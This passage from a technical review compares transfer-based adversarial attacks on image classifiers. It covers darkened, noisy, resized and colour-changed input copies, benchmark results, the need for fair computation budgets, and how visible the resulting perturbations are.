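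A better control uses five copies that differ in some way other than colour, such as added random noise, and keeps the steps, momentum and budget the same. If attacks made with colour copies transfer better than those made with noisy ones, the difference comes from the colour change itself. Another control, with five resized and padded copies, would show whether a different transformation improves transfer more for the same amount of computation.

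The baseline also needs as much tuning as CDAM. CDAM uses the noise strength that worked best in its own ablation, which gives it an advantage over a baseline left at its default settings.

### Darkened copies against noisy ones

Zhao and colleagues tested 23 transfer attacks and compared attacks of the same kind one to one. Earlier papers had often combined a new attack with an old one and compared the combination with the old one alone, which does not show whether the new attack is better than the old one. By Zhao and colleagues' count, none of the papers that introduced DIM, TIM, SIM, variance tuning and Admix had directly compared its attack with another input-transformation attack.

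In their own comparison, each of these five attacks averages five copies per iteration for 50 iterations. They reduced each attack to its main operation, so SIM only darkens the image, variance tuning only adds noise, and Admix only mixes in other pictures. The table gives success rates in per cent for adversarial images made on ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16. PGD, which uses no copies, is the baseline.

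| Copies | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PGD) | 43.6 | 79.6 | 72.7 | 21.2 |
| Mixed with other pictures (Admix) | 53.4 | 86.7 | 83.5 | 26.5 |
| Darkened (SIM) | 61.8 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 29.5 |
| Shifted (TIM) | 63.0 | 96.9 | 96.1 | 34.5 |
| Noisy (variance tuning) | 67.1 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 35.9 |
| Resized and padded (DIM) | 69.8 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 36.9 |

Darkened copies improve on PGD by 8 to 18 points, but the same number of noisy copies does better on all four targets. SIM's gain in this test is therefore not evidence that darkening has a special benefit. Random resizing and padding, the oldest of the five methods, does best on every target.

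This is the nearest thing to the noise control described above, but it tests only darkening, not hue, saturation, greyscale or channel copies. It also draws random darkening factors between 0.1 and 1, whereas the original SIM uses fixed factors down to 1/16. The four target models are normally trained, but darkening had its clearest advantage on the older adversarially trained models.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the ranking to how much each change varies the input. They measured the average change in the surrogate's highest class score, which was 0.23 for resizing, 0.0017 for shifting, 0.0004 for darkening and 0.0001 for noise. This explanation is weak, because noise transfers better than darkening despite its smaller value. Rises and falls in the score can also cancel out, so a change that strongly affects individual images could average near zero.

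### Running time and harder tests

Gradient counts don't include other computation, such as running a style-transfer network to make the copies. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, therefore argue for comparing attacks at equal running time. An attacker wants the highest success rate within the time available and has no reason to stop at a fixed number of iterations.

In a test of targeted attacks using four surrogates together, SMI-FGSM, which combines gradients from different regions of the image, did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing, at equal iterations. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast, and it did better at equal running time. Its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough, which still took less time than 40 iterations of Admix.

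These results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding about momentum, because targeted attacks generally need more iterations. In one of Suya and colleagues' untargeted tests, against an adversarially trained model, success peaked at around ten iterations. For colour copies, comparing attacks by time or by number of gradients should give similar results, since recolouring an image takes much less computation than passing it through a network.

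Suya and colleagues also recommend harder tests, because a good attack and a mediocre one look alike when nearly every attack succeeds. Against an adversarially trained model, the best and worst attacks in their tests differed by about 30 points.

### The choice of test images

Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 images that all four of their main convolutional networks classified correctly, and Suya and colleagues used 100 that all their targets classified correctly. This stops ordinary mistakes from counting as successful attacks. Such mistakes did count for an adversarially trained model that Zhao and colleagues tested but did not use to select the images. It misclassified 22.2% of the unperturbed images and 22.6% of the SIM images, so almost none of SIM's apparent success against this model came from the attack.

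Images that every model classifies correctly are probably easier than average, which could raise or lower the success rate. The models may be more confident about them, making the attack harder, or may rely on the same features, making transfer easier. The effect on the gap between two attacks should be smaller, because both are tested on the same images.

A success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points when measured on 1,000 images, and 4 points when measured on 100. Random brightness's lead of 2 to 3 points over DIM with some surrogates could therefore partly reflect the choice of images.

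### The ranking in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues compared 19 input-transformation attacks under one protocol. They used 1,000 ImageNet images resized to 224 × 224 pixels, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and usually MI-FGSM as the base attack. Each attack ran for ten steps with a perturbation budget of 16. They tested the attacks on seven other normally trained models, four of which were wholly or partly transformers, and on five defences.

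The next table gives average success rates, in per cent, for some of the attacks. The overall average comes from the benchmark and includes the surrogate, on which nearly every attack succeeds.

| Attack | Main change to the image | Seven unseen models | Five defences | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | Many operations with random perturbations | 96.5 | 82.0 | 91.2 |
| L2T | Learned combinations | 85.5 | 59.2 | 76.4 |
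| DeCoWA | Elastic warping | 81.8 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| BSR | Shuffling and rotating blocks | 84.5 | 54.3 | 74.0 |
| STM | Blending with a restyled version | 79.3 | 59.3 | 73.0 |
| SIA | Different changes in each block | 81.0 | 51.7 | 71.1 |
| DEM | Several resized versions | 76.4 | 50.2 | 68.1 |
| Admix | Mixing with other pictures, darkening | 61.1 | 41.7 | 56.6 |
| DIM | Resizing and padding | 50.9 | 38.1 | 49.6 |
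| SIM | Darkening | 48.5 | 36.5 | 47.9 |
| MI-FGSM | None | 34.3 | 31.5 | 38.3 |

None of the 19 attacks is a dedicated colour attack. SIM comes closest, and it ranks fifteenth. STM probably changes colours too, because restyling alters both colour and texture, but we can't tell from its result how much the colour change contributes.

SIM still improves on MI-FGSM by 10 to 22 points on every unseen normally trained model, including the transformers, so its gain is not confined to old convolutional networks. But DIM does slightly better overall with one gradient per step, while SIM needs five. The case for darkening at equal compute is therefore weak here too.

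The benchmark does not give each attack the same amount of computation. BSR's lead of 26 points over SIM, for example, may partly come from averaging more copies, since BSR normally uses 20. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation each attack uses. They also found that several later attacks did worse than earlier ones, and blame unfair comparisons in the original papers. Five of the later attacks, including SIM, have a lower overall average than DIM.

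Two of their other recommendations concern details that papers often leave out. One is to use the current pretrained weights for ResNet models, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. The other is to save adversarial images as ordinary image files before testing, because a real attacker usually could not deliver unrounded pixel values.

### Colour beside the leading geometric attacks

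Spatial Invariance Diversity (SID) is one of the strongest recent geometric attacks. Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, base it on the observation that a classifier usually recognises an object wherever it appears in the picture. At each step, SID makes 20 copies of the picture, shrinks each one slightly more than the last, down to 90% of the original size, and places it at a random position on a padded canvas. It also flips images and blocks at random, and blends a small version of the whole picture into some of the blocks.

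The table gives their average success rates in per cent for images made on Inception-v3 with a perturbation budget of 16. SSA, BSR, SIA and SID use 20 copies, while DIM uses its default setting.

| Attack | Four normally trained convolutional networks | ViT-B | Three ensemble-trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 65.0 | 23.8 | 26.7 |
| SSA | 84.3 | 39.2 | 49.6 |
| BSR | 92.4 | 47.0 | 45.3 |
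| SIA | 92.9 | 46.4 | 52.8 |
| SID | 94.7 | 58.1 | 67.9 |

The ensemble-trained networks allow a rough comparison with a colour attack. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Shu and colleagues reported 62.3% for the channel attack CAAM on adversarially trained models. They reported 49.2% for SSA, almost the same as Zhou and colleagues' 49.6%, which suggests that the two tests are similar. If so, CAAM would be ahead of BSR and SIA on these older targets and about 6 points behind SID. This comparison does not control for the number of copies, so it does not show that colour has an advantage at equal compute.

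Comparing success rates between papers can easily mislead. DIM attacks from a ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 with a budget of 16 succeeded 79.0% of the time in Zhou and colleagues' tests but 57.1% in the 2026 benchmark. This 22-point gap is larger than most of the gains that papers on colour attacks report. The two sets of tests used different versions of ResNet-50, and other details may also have differed.

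Zhou and colleagues' combined attacks give the best evidence that brightness changes can still help a leading geometric attack. SID combined with TIM averaged 83.2% success on eight unseen models. Adding SIM's darkened copies raised the average to 89.2% and success on ViT-B from 64.3% to 75.5%. However, SIM normally replaces each copy with five versions at different brightness levels. If Zhou and colleagues combined the attacks this way, each step needed 100 gradients instead of 20, and some of the 6-point gain could come from the extra computation.

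The same results show how stacking can exaggerate a new attack's lead. SID with TIM beat SIA with TIM and DIM by only 0.3 points, but adding SIM to SID with TIM raised the lead to 6.3 points. Most of that lead therefore comes from SIM, which Zhou and colleagues did not add to SIA.

Geometric attacks continue to develop. Liu and colleagues' 2026 attack, for instance, combines stretching with changes of perspective. A new colour attack should therefore be compared with these stronger attacks at an equal number of copies, not only with MI-FGSM or SIM.

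### Whether colour copies make the perturbation more visible

The target never receives the colour copies, but they can still affect how visible the perturbation is, because the budget limits the change in each colour channel and not the difference a person perceives.

Two changes that use the full budget of 16 per channel can look different. Adding 16 to all three channels of a grey pixel raises its luminance by 16 without tinting it. Adding 16 to red and blue and subtracting 16 from green lowers its luminance by only about 3 but turns it slightly purple.

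Zhao and colleagues measured visibility in several ways. The table includes ΔE, a colour difference designed to match human vision, and LPIPS, which compares the features a network extracts from the two images. Lower values mean a less visible change. The last column gives the approximate root-mean-square change per colour value on the 0 to 255 scale, calculated from the signal-to-noise ratios they report.

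| Attack | ΔE | LPIPS | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.662 | 0.175 | 10.0 |
| DIM | 0.666 | 0.176 | 10.2 |
| SIM | 0.668 | 0.187 | 10.5 |
| Noisy copies | 0.710 | 0.200 | 11.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.901 | 0.290 | 14.6 |

Darkened copies raise the colour difference by only about 1% over PGD, while MI-FGSM raises it by 36%. MI-FGSM ran for 10 iterations here and the copy-based attacks for 50, so MI-FGSM's larger steps may explain part of the gap. Published colour attacks nearly always include momentum, so their perturbations are probably more visible than SIM's in this table.

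MI-FGSM's larger perturbation also supports Dong and colleagues' suggestion that momentum may help transfer partly by using more of the budget. DIM's perturbation is almost the same size as PGD's but transfers much better, so size cannot explain DIM's success in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a network to identify which of 24 attacks had made a perturbation. It correctly identified 98% of MI-FGSM's perturbations but only 27% of SIM's, so darkening makes the attack much harder to identify.

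These measurements do not cover hue, saturation or greyscale copies. Greyscale copies push the three channels in the same direction, which should put more of the perturbation into luminance. People see fine detail better in luminance than in colour, so the perturbation could be more visible within the same budget. This needs testing with human viewers.
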